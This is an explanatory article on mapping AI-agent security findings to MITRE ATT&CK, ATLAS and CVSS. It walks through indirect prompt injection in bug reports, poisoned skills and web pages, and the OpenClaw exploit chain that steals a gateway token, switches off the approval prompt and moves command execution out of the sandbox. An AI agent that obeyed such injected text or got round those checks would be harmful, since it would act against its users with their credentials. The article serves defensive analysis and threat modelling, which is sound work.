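# Mapping AI-agent security findings to MITRE ATT&amp;CK and scoring their severity

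## What do ATT&amp;CK, ATLAS and CVSS each record about an AI agent?

MITRE ATT&CK is a public catalogue of how intruders behave when they attack computer networks. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, began it in 2013 to record what advanced hacking groups did inside Windows networks, so that its researchers could test whether their sensors would detect such behaviour. The catalogue now also covers macOS, Linux, cloud services, containers and other platforms, and security teams use its names and numbers as a common language. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates the severity of a single flaw in a product from 0 to 10, and organisations use the score to help decide what to repair first.

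ATT&CK and CVSS were developed around conventional software and human intruders. Organisations now also run AI agents, and people who find security problems in agents tend to report them in terms security teams already use, with an ATT&CK technique for the attack and a CVSS score for the flaw. How well those labels fit depends on what ATT&CK and CVSS record and what an agent consists of.

### The parts of an agent

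An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, which it uses to act on computers and services in repeated steps. The model itself only takes in text (often images too) and produces text. Ordinary software around the model, called the harness, does everything else. It assembles the model's input, carries out its tool calls and enforces permissions. A tool call is a structured request from the model, such as a command to run or an email to send, and the harness can carry it out or refuse it. Some writers say "scaffolding" instead of "harness". *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), a study from the AI company Anthropic, uses "scaffolding" for the code, architecture and tooling around a model that make it more capable, which includes the harness and somewhat more.

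The data files of MITRE ATLAS (2026), MITRE's companion catalogue for attacks on AI systems, describe tools that connect agents to other applications, access public or private data, and execute code. Many tools need credentials (passwords, keys or access tokens). The harness typically holds these and attaches them to the tool calls, so the agent acts with the authority of its user or of an account of its own. According to ATLAS, agents commonly have more permissions than standard user accounts, which makes them worth attacking.

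Many agents also have a memory, notes or past conversations that the harness stores and adds to the model's input in later sessions. Text that an attacker gets into the memory can therefore take effect long after the attacker has gone. A well-designed harness runs the agent's commands in a sandbox, a restricted environment (often a container) meant to confine them. The machine that the sandbox runs on is called the host. Some agents have no sandbox and run commands directly on the user's laptop, with the user's permissions.

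MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense also recommends starting a threat model, a systematic account of what could go wrong, with such a list of parts. It recommends first diagramming the system and its data flows, then identifying the critical components, and only then looking for ATT&CK techniques that an attacker could use against them.

### From a request to a tool call

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to read the newest bug report for a project and check whether the bug is still there. The harness builds the model's input from the vendor's standing instructions, a description of each available tool, any notes from memory, and the developer's message. The model replies with a tool call that names the tool for reading bug reports and gives the report's number. The harness checks that its permission settings allow the call, attaches the developer's access token for the bug tracker,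 and sends the request. The harness adds the text of the returned report to the model's input. The model then makes another tool call, a shell command that runs the project's tests. The harness runs the command in the sandbox and adds the output to the input. The model then answers that the bug is still there.

The tool call in this example was harmless, but a stranger wrote part of what the model read. Many open-source projects let anyone file a bug report. If a report includes an instruction to download and run a setup script before testing, the model may treat that instruction as part of its task and issue a tool call to carry it out. This is prompt injection, in which an attacker places text where a model will read it so that the model follows the attacker's instructions. It works because the developer's request and the stranger's report reach the model as one run of text, and the model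 can't reliably tell which parts carry authority. The harness then receives a well-formed tool call from its own model, of the same kind as the earlier harmless one, and runs the attacker's script unless a permission rule or a human stops the call.

Under MITRE ATLAS, the bug report is an indirect injection, because the text arrives through a data source that the model reads during normal work. In a direct injection, the attacker types the text to the model as its user. ATLAS has a separate entry for triggered injections, which are set off by a user's action or an event in the victim's environment and often target agents. ATLAS treats each type of injection as a possible foothold. The consequences depend on the agent's other parts, such as its tools and credentials. An agent with no tools can only give a bad answer, while one with a shell and the developer's tokens can do roughly what the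 developer can.

### Weakness, vulnerability, behaviour, severity

Several public systems could hold an entry about the bug-report attack, and each entry would stand for a different kind of thing.

| System | What an entry stands for | In the bug-report case |
|---|---|---|
| CWE (Common Weakness Enumeration) | A type of weakness | Improper access control, if the harness lacked a permission check that it should have had |
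| CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) | One vulnerability in one product | An identifier for the missing check in that product |
| ATT&CK | A behaviour of attackers | Command and Scripting Interpreter (T1059), as a candidate |
| ATLAS | A behaviour of attackers towards AI systems | LLM Prompt Injection: Indirect (AML.T0051.001) |
| CVSS | The severity of a vulnerability | A number from 0 to 10 |

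CWE's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* defines a weakness as an underlying condition that can lead to vulnerabilities in many products. A vulnerability is an instance of one or more weaknesses in a specific product, and someone can exploit it to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. One CWE entry can therefore describe the weakness behind many CVE records.

The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024) forbids the organisations that assign CVE identifiers from basing the decision solely on the type of technology, and gives artificial intelligence as an example. A flaw in an agent therefore qualifies on the same terms as any other. Two other rules still exclude many agent findings (a finding is any single reported security problem, whether from a test, an advisory or an incident). Products that were never publicly available should not receive identifiers,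 which excludes agents that a company builds for its own staff. A well-documented change to the default settings also should not count as a vulnerability if an authorised user made it, so a developer who switches off an agent's confirmation prompts and then suffers an injection may have a serious finding but no CVE. Insecure defaults should count, so the same missing prompt can be a vulnerability if the product ships that way.

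CVSS rates the severity of a vulnerability once one has been identified. The US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) publishes scores for CVE records, which current versions of CVSS class as low (0.1 to 3.9), medium (4.0 to 6.9), high (7.0 to 8.9) or critical (9.0 to 10.0). NVD's *Vulnerability Metrics* page states that CVSS does not measure risk. NVD provides only the base score, which reflects the vulnerability's innate characteristics and is meant to hold for every deployment. It leaves each organisation to adjust for its own circumstances and for changing threats. The same flaw therefore has the same base score whether the agent runs on an empty test machine or has access to the payroll. Where the vendor hasn't disclosed details, NVD's analysts assume the worst case, and they give a vulnerability published with no details a 10.0.

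The most important distinction for mapping is between a weakness and a behaviour. A weakness, such as a missing permission check, is a property of the software and exists whether or not anyone attacks it. An ATT&CK technique is a behaviour, something an attacker does, and it need not involve any flaw in the software. For example, an intruder who logs in with a stolen password uses the technique Valid Accounts, even though the login page works as intended.

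To get from one to the other, someone has to reason about what an attacker would do with the flaw. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2025) offers a sentence template for each vulnerability: the flaw lets the attacker use some exploitation technique, which enables a primary impact, which leads to a secondary impact. For the bug report, the primary impact is fairly clear, since the attacker can run commands. The secondary impact could be theft of the access token, deletion of the source code, or nothing much, and the flaw alone does not determine which. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Using MITRE ATT&CK® to Describe Vulnerabilities* acknowledges that some types of vulnerability have too many possible exploitation scenarios to list. Prompt injection against an agent with a dozen tools seems to be one of these types. An ATT&CK label on a flaw that nobody has yet exploited is therefore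 a prediction, and competent analysts can disagree about it.

### The structure of ATT&CK

ATT&CK sorts behaviour by purpose and then by method. A tactic is the attacker's immediate goal, a technique is a way of reaching it, and a sub-technique is a more specific version of a technique. MITRE ATT&CK gives the example of credential access, which is a tactic. One technique for it is dumping credentials from the operating system, and one sub-technique is dumping them from a particular Windows store, the Local Security Authority secrets. A procedure is the specific way an attacker carried out a technique or sub-technique. For example, an intruder might use the PowerShell scripting language to inject code into a Windows process and read passwords from its memory. That is one procedure, but it contains three behaviours: PowerShell, process injection and credential dumping. Techniques have identifiers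 such as T1059, and a suffix marks a sub-technique, as in T1587.001. Procedures have no identifiers of their own and appear as examples on technique pages.

This matters for agents because the new part of an attack is often the procedure. In the bug-report case, the tactic is Execution, the technique may be Command and Scripting Interpreter, and the shell is an ordinary Unix shell. None of those labels records the new part, which is that the attacker reached the shell by writing an English sentence in a bug tracker. The tactics also don't give the sequence of an attack, since they have no fixed order and an intrusion need not include all of them.

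Findings about agents mostly refer to ATT&CK's Enterprise matrix, which covers company networks; separate matrices cover mobile devices and industrial control systems. In version 20, released on 13 October 2026, the Enterprise matrix has 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques, according to MITRE ATT&CK's *Updates* (2026). Older mappings often mention 14 tactics. MITRE split Defense Evasion into Stealth and Defense Impairment in version 19, in April 2026, according to that month's MITRE ATT&CK *Updates* (2026), so a mapping without a version number is ambiguous.

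For new ATT&CK entries, MITRE asks for evidence that real adversaries have used the behaviour in real operations. Its *Contribute* page excludes hypothetical techniques, laboratory proofs of concept and anything that only red teams (testers who play the attacker) have done. The *Frequently Asked Questions* also allow published research on new techniques close to what adversaries commonly do. However, they still describe ATT&CK as having two parts, while version 20 has three, so they are probably older and the *Contribute* page is the safer guide to current practice.

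The rule has a large effect for agents, because much of what the field knows about attacking them comes from researchers' demonstrations. A demonstration cannot add a new technique to the catalogue, however convincing it is. Analysts can still label the demonstrated attack with an existing technique, because the rule only governs what enters the catalogue. When a new kind of attack has no technique of its own, an analyst will therefore look for the nearest technique that intruders used before agents existed.

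### What ATLAS adds

MITRE built ATLAS for attacks on AI systems because traditional models "do not fully capture the unique attack paths introduced by AI" (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026, *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*). Like ATT&CK, ATLAS is organized into tactics, techniques and sub-techniques, but it now has monthly releases, while ATT&CK has roughly two a year. A recent phase of work with industry added more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques to ATLAS.

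The July 2026 ATLAS data contain 16 tactics. Fourteen link to an ATT&CK tactic, among them Execution, Privilege Escalation and Exfiltration. The two without a link are AI Model Access, which covers ways of gaining access to a model, and AI Attack Staging, which covers preparations such as poisoning a model or building a substitute model to practise on. ATLAS still had a single Defense Evasion tactic in July, three months after ATT&CK had divided its own.

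Individual techniques can carry the same kind of link. The ATLAS entry Command and Scripting Interpreter (AML.T0050) links to T1059 in ATT&CK, and its text describes shells and scripts in general, without mentioning agents. AI Agent Tool Invocation (AML.T0053), which covers attackers who get an agent to use its tools, has no link. A missing link means only that the entry has no ATT&CK original, and an ATT&CK technique may still fit a given attack. For example, the description of AML.T0053 includes using a model connected to a command interpreter to execute arbitrary instructions, which is at least close to T1059.

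Platform labels show what kind of system an entry concerns. "Predictive AI" covers models that classify or forecast, "Generative AI" covers models that produce text or images, and "Agentic AI" covers agents. "Enterprise" marks behaviour in ordinary computer systems, and most entries with ATT&CK links have this label. Prompt injection is labelled generative and agentic, but its triggered form and AI Agent Tool Invocation are labelled only agentic.

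The maturity label is where ATLAS departs furthest from its parent. Instead of excluding what nobody has seen in real operations, it grades the evidence. MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) introduced three grades in September of that year:

- Feasible: the technique has worked in a research or academic setting.
- Demonstrated: it has worked in a red-team exercise, or in a demonstration on a realistic AI-enabled system.
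- Realized: a threat actor has used it in a real incident against an AI-enabled system.

In the July 2026 data, prompt injection as a whole and its direct form are graded Realized, and the indirect and triggered forms are graded Demonstrated. The scale measures evidence about AI systems in particular, so some grades look odd. Command and Scripting Interpreter is one of the most common techniques intruders use, and ATT&CK would not list it without real cases, yet its ATLAS counterpart is only Demonstrated. Some grades also don't match their own entries. Deepfake-Assisted Phishing has the lowest grade, Feasible, although its description cites several reported frauds, including one said to have cost the engineering firm Arup $25 million. The grades are useful for a first sorting, but anyone who relies on one should read its entry.

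### Two uses of ATT&CK

Writers on AI security apply ATT&CK to agents in two different ways, often without saying which they mean. Some apply it to attacks on an organisation's agent, as in the bug-report case. An attacker manipulates the agent, and the technique describes what the attacker did through it. Others apply it to attackers who use agents or plain chatbots as tools, against targets that may contain no AI.

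Guru and colleagues studied what criminals and spies do with AI. They took 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and mapped the account holders' requests to version 18 of ATT&CK. The most common technique was Develop Capabilities (T1587), mostly in the form of writing malware, which 574 of the accounts had done. In one espionage campaign, the attackers ran Anthropic's coding agent on their own machine, with penetration-testing tools attached, and had it carry out much of the intrusion. These findings cannot show how often anyone hijacks a company's agent, or by what route, so a reader who treats them as a ranking of threats to agents will prepare for the wrong things.

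Attacks on AI agents and attacks carried out with them are easy to confuse because they share ATT&CK identifiers. T1059 can mean that a stranger's text led a company's agent to run a shell command, or that an intruder's own agent ran one on a server it had broken into. In the first case, the evidence is largely in the logs of the company's harness and sandbox, and better permission checks might have prevented the attack. In the second, the evidence is on the server and in the account records of the AI provider, which can close the intruder's account. MITRE ATT&CK's announcement of version 20 covers both subjects in one phrase, "AI-focused and AI-enabled Techniques", alongside a new campaign entry for an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure.

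A reader can usually tell which use a report describes from who deployed the agent. ATLAS lists the possibility that an attacker hijacks an agent and uses it to relay commands inside the victim's network. Such an agent is still the victim's and runs with the victim's credentials and harness.

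## How is a security finding about an agent mapped to ATT&amp;CK?

To map a finding, an analyst splits the attack into separate actions and looks for the ATT&CK technique that describes each one. Many findings end up with several techniques, because an attacker often needs several actions to get from a first foothold to anything valuable. A workable order is:

1. State what the attacker did, one action at a time, in ordinary words.
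2. Ask what the attacker wanted from each action at that moment. The answer gives the tactic.
3. Choose the technique under that tactic whose description fits the action, and a sub-technique if the details are good enough.
4. Record the evidence, such as a log entry, a captured request or a published exploit.
5. Mark everything that the evidence doesn't show and the analyst has inferred.

An analyst who starts from the ATT&CK catalogue instead of a plain description of the finding may assign Command and Scripting Interpreter (T1059) because the agent has a shell, without checking whether the attacker ever got a command to run. Marking which parts of a mapping are inferred matters most for findings from researchers' tests, where the label is partly a prediction.

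### One flaw in OpenClaw

OpenClaw is an open-source AI agent that people run on their own devices as a personal assistant, often with access to their messages, accounts and computer. The security company depthfirst found the flaw CVE-2026-25253 in OpenClaw and published the fullest account of it, *1-Click RCE To Steal Your OpenClaw Data and Keys (CVE-2026-25253)* (2026). RCE, or remote code execution, means running one's own commands on someone else's machine.

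Users can control OpenClaw through a web page. The page connects to the gateway, a server program that is part of the harness and manages the agent's settings, including its safety settings. A stored token proves that the page is authorized to connect.

The flaw was that the page accepted a gateway address from the link that opened it. The page then saved the address, connected at once and sent the token, so a link containing the attacker's address delivered the token to the attacker.

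The stolen token alone was not enough against most installations, because most people run OpenClaw so that only programs on the same machine can reach the gateway. The researcher got around this by using the victim's browser. Browsers normally restrict how one website can interact with another, but for WebSocket connections (lasting two-way connections) they rely on the server to check which site a connection comes from. OpenClaw's gateway didn't check, so a script on the attacker's page could connect to it from the victim's browser and log in with the stolen token.

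The token carried administrator rights, including the right to change what needs the user's approval. The script then sent three requests:

- The first switched off the prompt that asks the user before a dangerous command runs.
- The second changed the setting for where commands run, from a container to the host.
- The third ran a Bash command that wrote the word "hacked" to a file.

According to depthfirst, all this took milliseconds once the victim had opened the page. The script sent every request to the gateway, with no prompt injection and no involvement from the language model. A finding about an agent can be an ordinary software flaw in the harness. Such a finding is often easier to map than a prompt injection because each action is a plain request from the attacker.

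Three of the actions give the three techniques that come up most often in this kind of work:

| What the attacker did | Technique and tactic | Evidence | What the analyst infers | What the CVE record contains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logged in to the gateway with the stolen token | Valid Accounts (T1078), Privilege Escalation | The login step of the published exploit | That a gateway token counts as an account | The leak of the token, but not the login |
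| Changed a setting so that commands run outside the container | Escape to Host (T1611), Privilege Escalation | The request that changes the setting | That the victim used the sandbox, and that changing a setting counts as an escape | Nothing |
| Ran a Bash command on the host | Command and Scripting Interpreter (T1059), Execution | The request that contains the command | Only the damage, since the test command was harmless | Nothing |

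The CVE supports the second row, T1611, only where the user had turned on OpenClaw's optional sandbox. Otherwise, commands already ran on the host and there was nothing to escape from. The researcher also stresses that the exploit needed no flaw in the sandbox, because the gateway let anyone with the right token switch it off.

MITRE's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026), the official record, covers only the start of the chain. Its one-sentence description ends with the page sending the token. The record also gives a weakness type (CWE-669, Incorrect Resource Transfer Between Spheres), a CVSS base score of 8.8 and a note from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) that a proof of concept exists. It does not mention the missing check on WebSocket connections, the approval prompt, the sandbox or the final command. An analyst with only this record could support the theft of a token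 and reasonably predict that someone would use it, but would be guessing if they mapped the finding to Escape to Host.

The project's own advisory, as given in GitLab's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026), adds that an attacker can change the sandbox and tool-policy settings and then run code, even if the gateway only accepts connections from its own machine. The CVE record links to the advisory and to the researcher's write-up, but a tool that reads only the record's description field will miss these steps.

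### MITRE's method for a CVE

The template sentence from the Center for Threat-Informed Defense gives each technique one of three roles: the method of exploitation, the first benefit the attacker gains (the primary impact), or what the attacker can then do with that benefit (the secondary impact). For example, if a product sends passwords over the network unencrypted, the attacker listens to the traffic (Network Sniffing, T1040), obtains the passwords (Unsecured Credentials, T1552) and logs in with them (Valid Accounts, T1078).

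Analysts can look up candidate techniques by the type of vulnerability, by the functionality the attacker gains, or by the steps needed to exploit the vulnerability. One worked example is CVE-2018-17900, a flaw in industrial controllers whose web application protected credentials badly. For general credential management errors, the table of vulnerability types lists Unsecured Credentials as the primary impact and Valid Accounts as the secondary one. It lists no exploitation technique, because attackers can exploit such errors in too many ways. The analyst therefore looks at the exploitation steps and adds Exploit Public-Facing Application (T1190), because the attacker gets in through a web application.

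The same method gives a sensible result for OpenClaw. The victim opens a malicious link (T1204.001), and the attacker obtains unsecured credentials (T1552) and uses them to access a valid account (T1078). These steps fill all three roles before the attacker reaches the sandbox. The Center found that three steps are usually the most anyone can reasonably describe, and that an attacker with a valid account has too many options to list. Escape to Host and Command and Scripting Interpreter therefore describe the published exploit more than the vulnerability. An analyst can include them but should cite the exploit as evidence.

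The lookup tables also allow a different mapping. In its February 2026 investigation of OpenClaw, MITRE (2026) describes the connection through the victim's browser as cross-site request forgery, an attack in which one website makes a visitor's browser send requests to another. The Center's table lists Exploitation for Privilege Escalation (T1068) as the primary impact of that type of flaw. The security company Hive Pro (2026) also maps the OpenClaw flaw to T1068, and to Steal Application Access Token (T1528), which is more specific than Unsecured Credentials.

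T1068 makes sense for the flaw as a whole, since the flaw let a stranger's web page gain administrator rights. It fits the individual actions less well, because after the login the attacker only used rights that the token already had. Analysts can reasonably disagree here because some label the vulnerability and others label the steps of the attack, so a mapping should make clear which it describes.

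The Center for Threat-Informed Defense has applied its method to the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue, CISA's list of flaws that attackers have used in practice. It based those mappings on published accounts of how attackers exploited each flaw, and left out theoretical and proof-of-concept exploits. CISA's note on the OpenClaw flaw, dated 3 February 2026, records only a proof of concept, so on that evidence the flaw would not have qualified.

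### MITRE's investigation of OpenClaw

MITRE examined four OpenClaw cases dated between 25 January and 3 February 2026 and published its results on 9 February. It mapped the cases to ATLAS, so anyone who reports in ATT&CK terms has to translate the mappings.

In the earliest case, a researcher found hundreds of OpenClaw control interfaces open to the public internet. The researcher could read the credentials of connected services from a configuration file, and got the agent to run commands as root (the user with full privileges) inside its container by chatting with it. The second case was a test with a poisoned skill (skills are add-ons that users download from a shared registry). The skill contained a hidden prompt that led to code running on the user's system, and flaws in the registry's interface helped make the skill look trustworthy. The skill was downloaded more than 4,000 times within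 an hour. The third case was CVE-2026-25253. In the last case, researchers at the security company HiddenLayer hid instructions in a web page. The agent read the page and ran a script, which planted further instructions in the agent's future system prompts (the standing instructions at the start of the model's input). The attacker could then keep sending the agent commands from a remote server.

These cases show why an analyst should map each chain separately. In the first case, the researcher got root inside the container, and MITRE's summary describes nothing further. Root access alone doesn't support a mapping to Escape to Host, which would need evidence that something left the container, as there is for CVE-2026-25253.

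MITRE wanted to find "chokepoint techniques", its announcement's term for techniques that attackers rely on across many attacks (summarized in Sundar (2026), *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques*). The techniques common to the investigations were direct and indirect prompt injection, tool invocation and changes to the agent's configuration. Because the sample is only four cases, all from OpenClaw and within ten days, the result is a good guide to what to fix in that product but weak evidence about agents in general.

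MITRE lists Escape to Host under Privilege Escalation and grades it Demonstrated, with mitigations still under investigation at that date. It also counts seven new techniques as unique to OpenClaw, but says all the techniques had been demonstrated or realized elsewhere. By "unique", it may mean "first documented in OpenClaw".

ATLAS has a more detailed case study of CVE-2026-25253, with nine steps. A copy in PromptRiskDB's *OpenClaw 1-Click Remote Code Execution* shows the tactic for six of them. It lists the login with the stolen token and the move out of the container as Privilege Escalation, and switching off the approval prompt as Defense Evasion. ATT&CK lists Valid Accounts under several tactics, including Privilege Escalation and Initial Access. Initial Access would be just as defensible for the OpenClaw login, since the attacker had no access to the gateway before it. The choice of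 tactic doesn't change the technique, but it would change the totals for a team that counts findings by tactic.

### Mapping before anything has happened

Threat modelling uses the same vocabulary but starts from a system's design instead of an attack. An attack graph shows the result as a network of conditions and steps that lead to the attacker's goal.

*ATAG* (Gandhi, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that produces such graphs for applications in which several agents work together. The tool extends MulVAL, an older open-source program that derives attacks by logical inference. The user supplies facts, and each rule defines what an attacker can achieve if certain facts hold. That achievement can then serve as a condition in the next rule, so single steps join into a chain.

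The tool needs a description of the application: which agents take input from users, which pass data to each other, which reach the internet, which tools they have and which language model each one runs on. It also needs a list of missing safeguards, such as a filter on incoming text. The researchers built a database to supply the vulnerabilities. Each record describes one attack procedure against one version of a model. It gives the tools involved, a severity, a category from the security organisation OWASP, a tactic and technique from ATLAS rather than ATT&CK, and the success rate if the source reports one. When the paper appeared in 2025, the database had 44 records covering 37 model versions, drawn from three papers and the researchers' own attacks.

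The first test was a trip planner with three agents, which pick the city, research it and write the itinerary. The attacker adds an instruction to the user's request, telling the agents to prefer a certain blog. The research agent visits the blog and reads invisible text recommending a place the attacker chose, which then ends up in the itinerary. The resulting graph has three linked goals: prompt injection in the first agent, excessive agency (doing more than its task requires) in the second, and misinformation in the third. Each depends on the one before, so a filter on the first agent's input would break this chain. The graph for the second test, an email assistant, has two harmful results, leaks of the agents' instructions and of the user's mail.

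ATAG can also rank attack paths by risk, using each attack's reported success rate as its likelihood and multiplying the likelihoods along a path. This is only sound if the steps succeed or fail independently, which is doubtful when one attacker's text passes through several agents running on the same model.

Gandhi and colleagues wrote rules for the same attacks that they carried out, so the graphs show only that ATAG can represent known attacks, not that it can find unknown ones. The database also goes out of date quickly, because its records are for particular model versions and a new model starts with none.

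Someone modelling OpenClaw before January 2026 could still have used a rule of this kind. An attacker with a gateway token can run commands on the host if the token allows changes to the settings and one of those settings controls whether commands stay in the sandbox. This rule follows from the product's design, so the threat model could have included Valid Accounts, Escape to Host and Command and Scripting Interpreter before anyone knew how to steal a token. ATAG's database would not have covered the token theft, because its records concern language models and the leak was in a web page. MulVAL's original form suits the theft better because it accepts a CVE in a named program as a fact.

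### How accurate are mappings?

Mapping by hand is slow, and several groups have tried to automate it. In *A Systematic Approach to Predict the Impact of Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities Using LLMs*, Høst, Lison and Moonen (2025) tested how well language models can do this mapping. They used 296 CVEs with 806 technique labels from the KEV mappings and set aside a fifth of the CVEs for testing.

Their system, TRIAGE, has two parts. One part asks a model questions based on MITRE's method, such as which type of vulnerability a description fits, and looks up the techniques in MITRE's tables. The other gives the model ATT&CK's enterprise techniques and a large set of CVEs that MITRE has already labelled, and asks for the ten most likely techniques in order. TRIAGE then merges the two lists. The better of the two models they tried was OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, which gave these results on the test set:

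| Role of the technique | Labels in the whole dataset | Labels with techniques outside MITRE's method | Correct techniques found in the top 5 | Correct techniques found in the top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploitation technique | 306 | 14 | 73% | 82% |
| Primary impact | 256 | 34 | 52% | 77% |
| Secondary impact | 244 | 58 | 20% | 80% |

A list of ten candidates helps an analyst, but a mapping requires choosing among them. When the part that learns from examples produced an unranked set of techniques instead, 35% of its exploitation techniques matched MITRE's labels, as did 33% of its primary impacts and 5% of its secondary impacts. The part based on MITRE's tables found 72% of the exploitation techniques, but only a fifth of those it proposed were correct. A full run took about 50 seconds and cost seven US cents per CVE, so the system is a cheap source of suggestions.

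Both models date from 2024, and current ones would probably do better. But some of the difficulty comes from the CVE descriptions, which, as Høst and colleagues point out, often lack the detail needed to work out secondary impacts. For example, the single sentence in the OpenClaw record gives even a very capable model no grounds for Escape to Host. The researchers also closely examine only CVEs in conventional software, and they warn that performance may differ outside the KEV catalogue.

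The labels are also a problem. As the table shows, nearly a quarter of the secondary impacts are techniques that MITRE's method doesn't contain, so the people who assigned them must have drawn on other knowledge. The method permits this, but the results are uneven. The dataset lists twelve secondary impacts for one flaw in a password-management product, none of which the researchers could derive from the description with MITRE's method. It lists no impacts for a flaw in a VMware product, although the description names a vulnerability type for which MITRE's tables list three. TRIAGE lost marks for proposing plausible impacts for the VMware flaw.

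These figures compare a model with one set of labels, not how often two human analysts would agree. The uneven labels suggest that human agreement is far from perfect, particularly on what happens after the first impact. The researchers call for standard annotation guidelines and say expert mapping is more subjective at the sub-technique level. They avoided part of the problem by replacing each sub-technique with its parent in the part of TRIAGE that learns from examples. Teams that compare mappings from different analysts could do the same.

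### Mappings and versions

A correct mapping can also become outdated. The OpenClaw flaw became public on 1 February 2026, when ATT&CK was at version 18.1, and MITRE's *Version History* dates version 19 to 28 April. Version 18 already had separate techniques for the steps involving the token, the sandbox and the shell. The versioning problem arises only for the action that switched off the approval prompt.

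In version 18, the natural choice for that action was Impair Defenses (T1562), under the tactic Defense Evasion. Version 19 split the tactic into Stealth and Defense Impairment and removed the technique. According to Elastic's *Remap detection rules to MITRE ATT&CK v19*, MITRE merged T1562 and two of its sub-techniques, T1562.001 and T1562.006, into a new technique, Disable or Modify Tools (T1685), and gave the remaining sub-techniques new identifiers. Most of the other Defense Evasion techniques moved to Stealth or Defense Impairment, but a few moved to Execution, Lateral Movement or Privilege Escalation.

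T1685 is a reasonable new label for the approval prompt. Its description in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Enterprise ATT&CK Changelog* mostly concerns products such as antivirus software and logging agents, but it also covers disrupting other preventive mechanisms, and a prompt that stops dangerous commands is one.

An outdated technique number is easy to notice, because a search for T1562 in the current catalogue will return nothing or a notice that MITRE has withdrawn it. A reused tactic number is harder to notice. According to D3 Security's *MITRE ATT&CK v19 Drops April 28*, Stealth took over Defense Evasion's old identifier, TA0005, while Defense Impairment received a new one, TA0112. A dashboard that counts findings under TA0005 will still work after the update, but it will mix old findings about disabled defences with new ones about hiding. The Center's lookup table for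 CVEs was also written for the older numbering and gives T1562 for "Disable protections".

Each entry in a mapping should therefore include the version, for example "T1078, Valid Accounts, ATT&CK v18.1". An ATLAS mapping needs its release too, since ATLAS changes monthly. Converting old entries takes some judgement when two tactics have replaced the old one. For example, ATLAS filed the OpenClaw connection through the victim's browser under Defense Evasion, but neither of its replacements, Stealth and Defense Impairment, fits well because the attacker did not hide or disable anything at that point. The analyst has to return to the plain description of what the attacker did and choose a tactic again.

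## When does an agent's tool call count as command execution?

An agent's tool call fits ATT&CK's technique for running commands, T1059, only if an interpreter ran something and an attacker controlled what it ran. An interpreter is a program that carries out instructions written as text, such as a Unix shell or Python. MITRE's *Command and Scripting Interpreter* (2017) defines T1059 as the abuse of command and script interpreters to execute commands, scripts or binaries. The technique belongs to the tactic Execution, which MITRE reserves for techniques that run adversary-controlled code on a local or remote system.

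T1059 has 13 sub-techniques, one for each kind of interpreter. Findings about agents mostly involve Unix Shell (T1059.004) and Python (T1059.006), or PowerShell (T1059.001) and Windows Command Shell (T1059.003) on Windows machines. Others cover AppleScript, Visual Basic, JavaScript, Lua, the Windows automation languages AutoHotKey and AutoIT, and the command interfaces of network devices, hypervisors and containers. Cloud API (T1059.009) extends the technique furthest, to malicious commands sent to a cloud provider's programming interface, including from ordinary program code. A tool call that starts or deletes a cloud server can therefore count even if no shell was opened.

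AML.T0050, the counterpart in MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), repeats the ATT&CK description almost word for word but has no sub-techniques to specify the kind of interpreter. An analyst who maps only to ATLAS should therefore note the interpreter separately.

The ATT&CK page offers little precedent for attacks on agents. Nearly all of its examples are malware and hacking groups. The only one that involves an AI agent comes from the breach of Mexican government infrastructure, in which the attacker had Anthropic's Claude Code create a reverse shell (a connection that gives the attacker a command prompt) on a cloud-hosted system. That agent was the attacker's own tool, so the example doesn't settle the harder question of how to classify a command that the victim's agent runs.

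### Commands are a coding agent's normal work

Conventional detection depends on most programs in an office having no reason to open a shell. For Linux machines, MITRE recommends looking for shells started by users or processes that don't normally start them, especially together with network tools such as curl or ssh. But a coding agent's harness routinely starts shells, and developers routinely use curl for downloads.

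It is hard to tell from commands alone whether an agent is following malicious instructions. In *Your AI, My Shell*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) planted such instructions in files that coding editors read, then recorded every command the editors ran. In tests on one Python project, the command for creating a directory appeared 175 times, although only nine of the 314 planted instructions called for it. One planted instruction was to list the machine's environment variables, which often contain credentials, but a developer might run the same one-word command while debugging.

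A shell command in an agent's log is evidence only that an interpreter ran. To use T1059, the analyst also has to trace the command back to an attacker.

### Four cases

In October 2026, ATT&CK version 20 added Indirect Prompt Injection (T1698) and Direct Prompt Injection (T1699). Rees's *Interactive MITRE ATT&CK Matrix* lists both under Execution. Before then, an analyst could label the interpreter (T1059) but not the injected text that led to its use. Mappings made in earlier versions will therefore often show T1059 alone for attacks that should now be labeled with both T1059 and a prompt injection technique.

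The choice of tactic is debatable. In *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (April 2026), Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu argued that manipulating a model's input is a separate stage of attack with no equivalent in ATT&CK, because the attacker needs neither to run code nor to get past a control. ATT&CK version 20 names the behaviour but lists it under Execution, the tactic for running code. This works well when the injection leads to a shell command but is awkward when the only result is an email.

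| What happened | Technique that fits best | Does T1059 also apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Injected text made the agent run a shell command | Indirect Prompt Injection (T1698) | Yes |
| A flaw in the harness let an outsider run code without the model | Exploit Public-Facing Application (T1190) or Exploitation for Client Execution (T1203) | Only if the code went through an interpreter |
| The user approved or ran a harmful command | User Execution (T1204) | Yes, if the command went through an interpreter |
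| Injected text made the agent send an email | Indirect Prompt Injection (T1698), plus a technique for what the email achieved | No |

If an agent runs a setup script because of a hidden instruction in a bug report, the analyst can map the injection to T1698 and the script to Unix Shell (T1059.004). ATLAS also has a label for the step in between, AI Agent Tool Invocation (AML.T0053), in which an attacker uses access to an agent to invoke its tools. The analyst needs evidence that the attacker's text reached the model and that the command did what the text asked. The T1059 label is weak if the text asked for a package that the project needed anyway, because the agent might have installed it without any attack.

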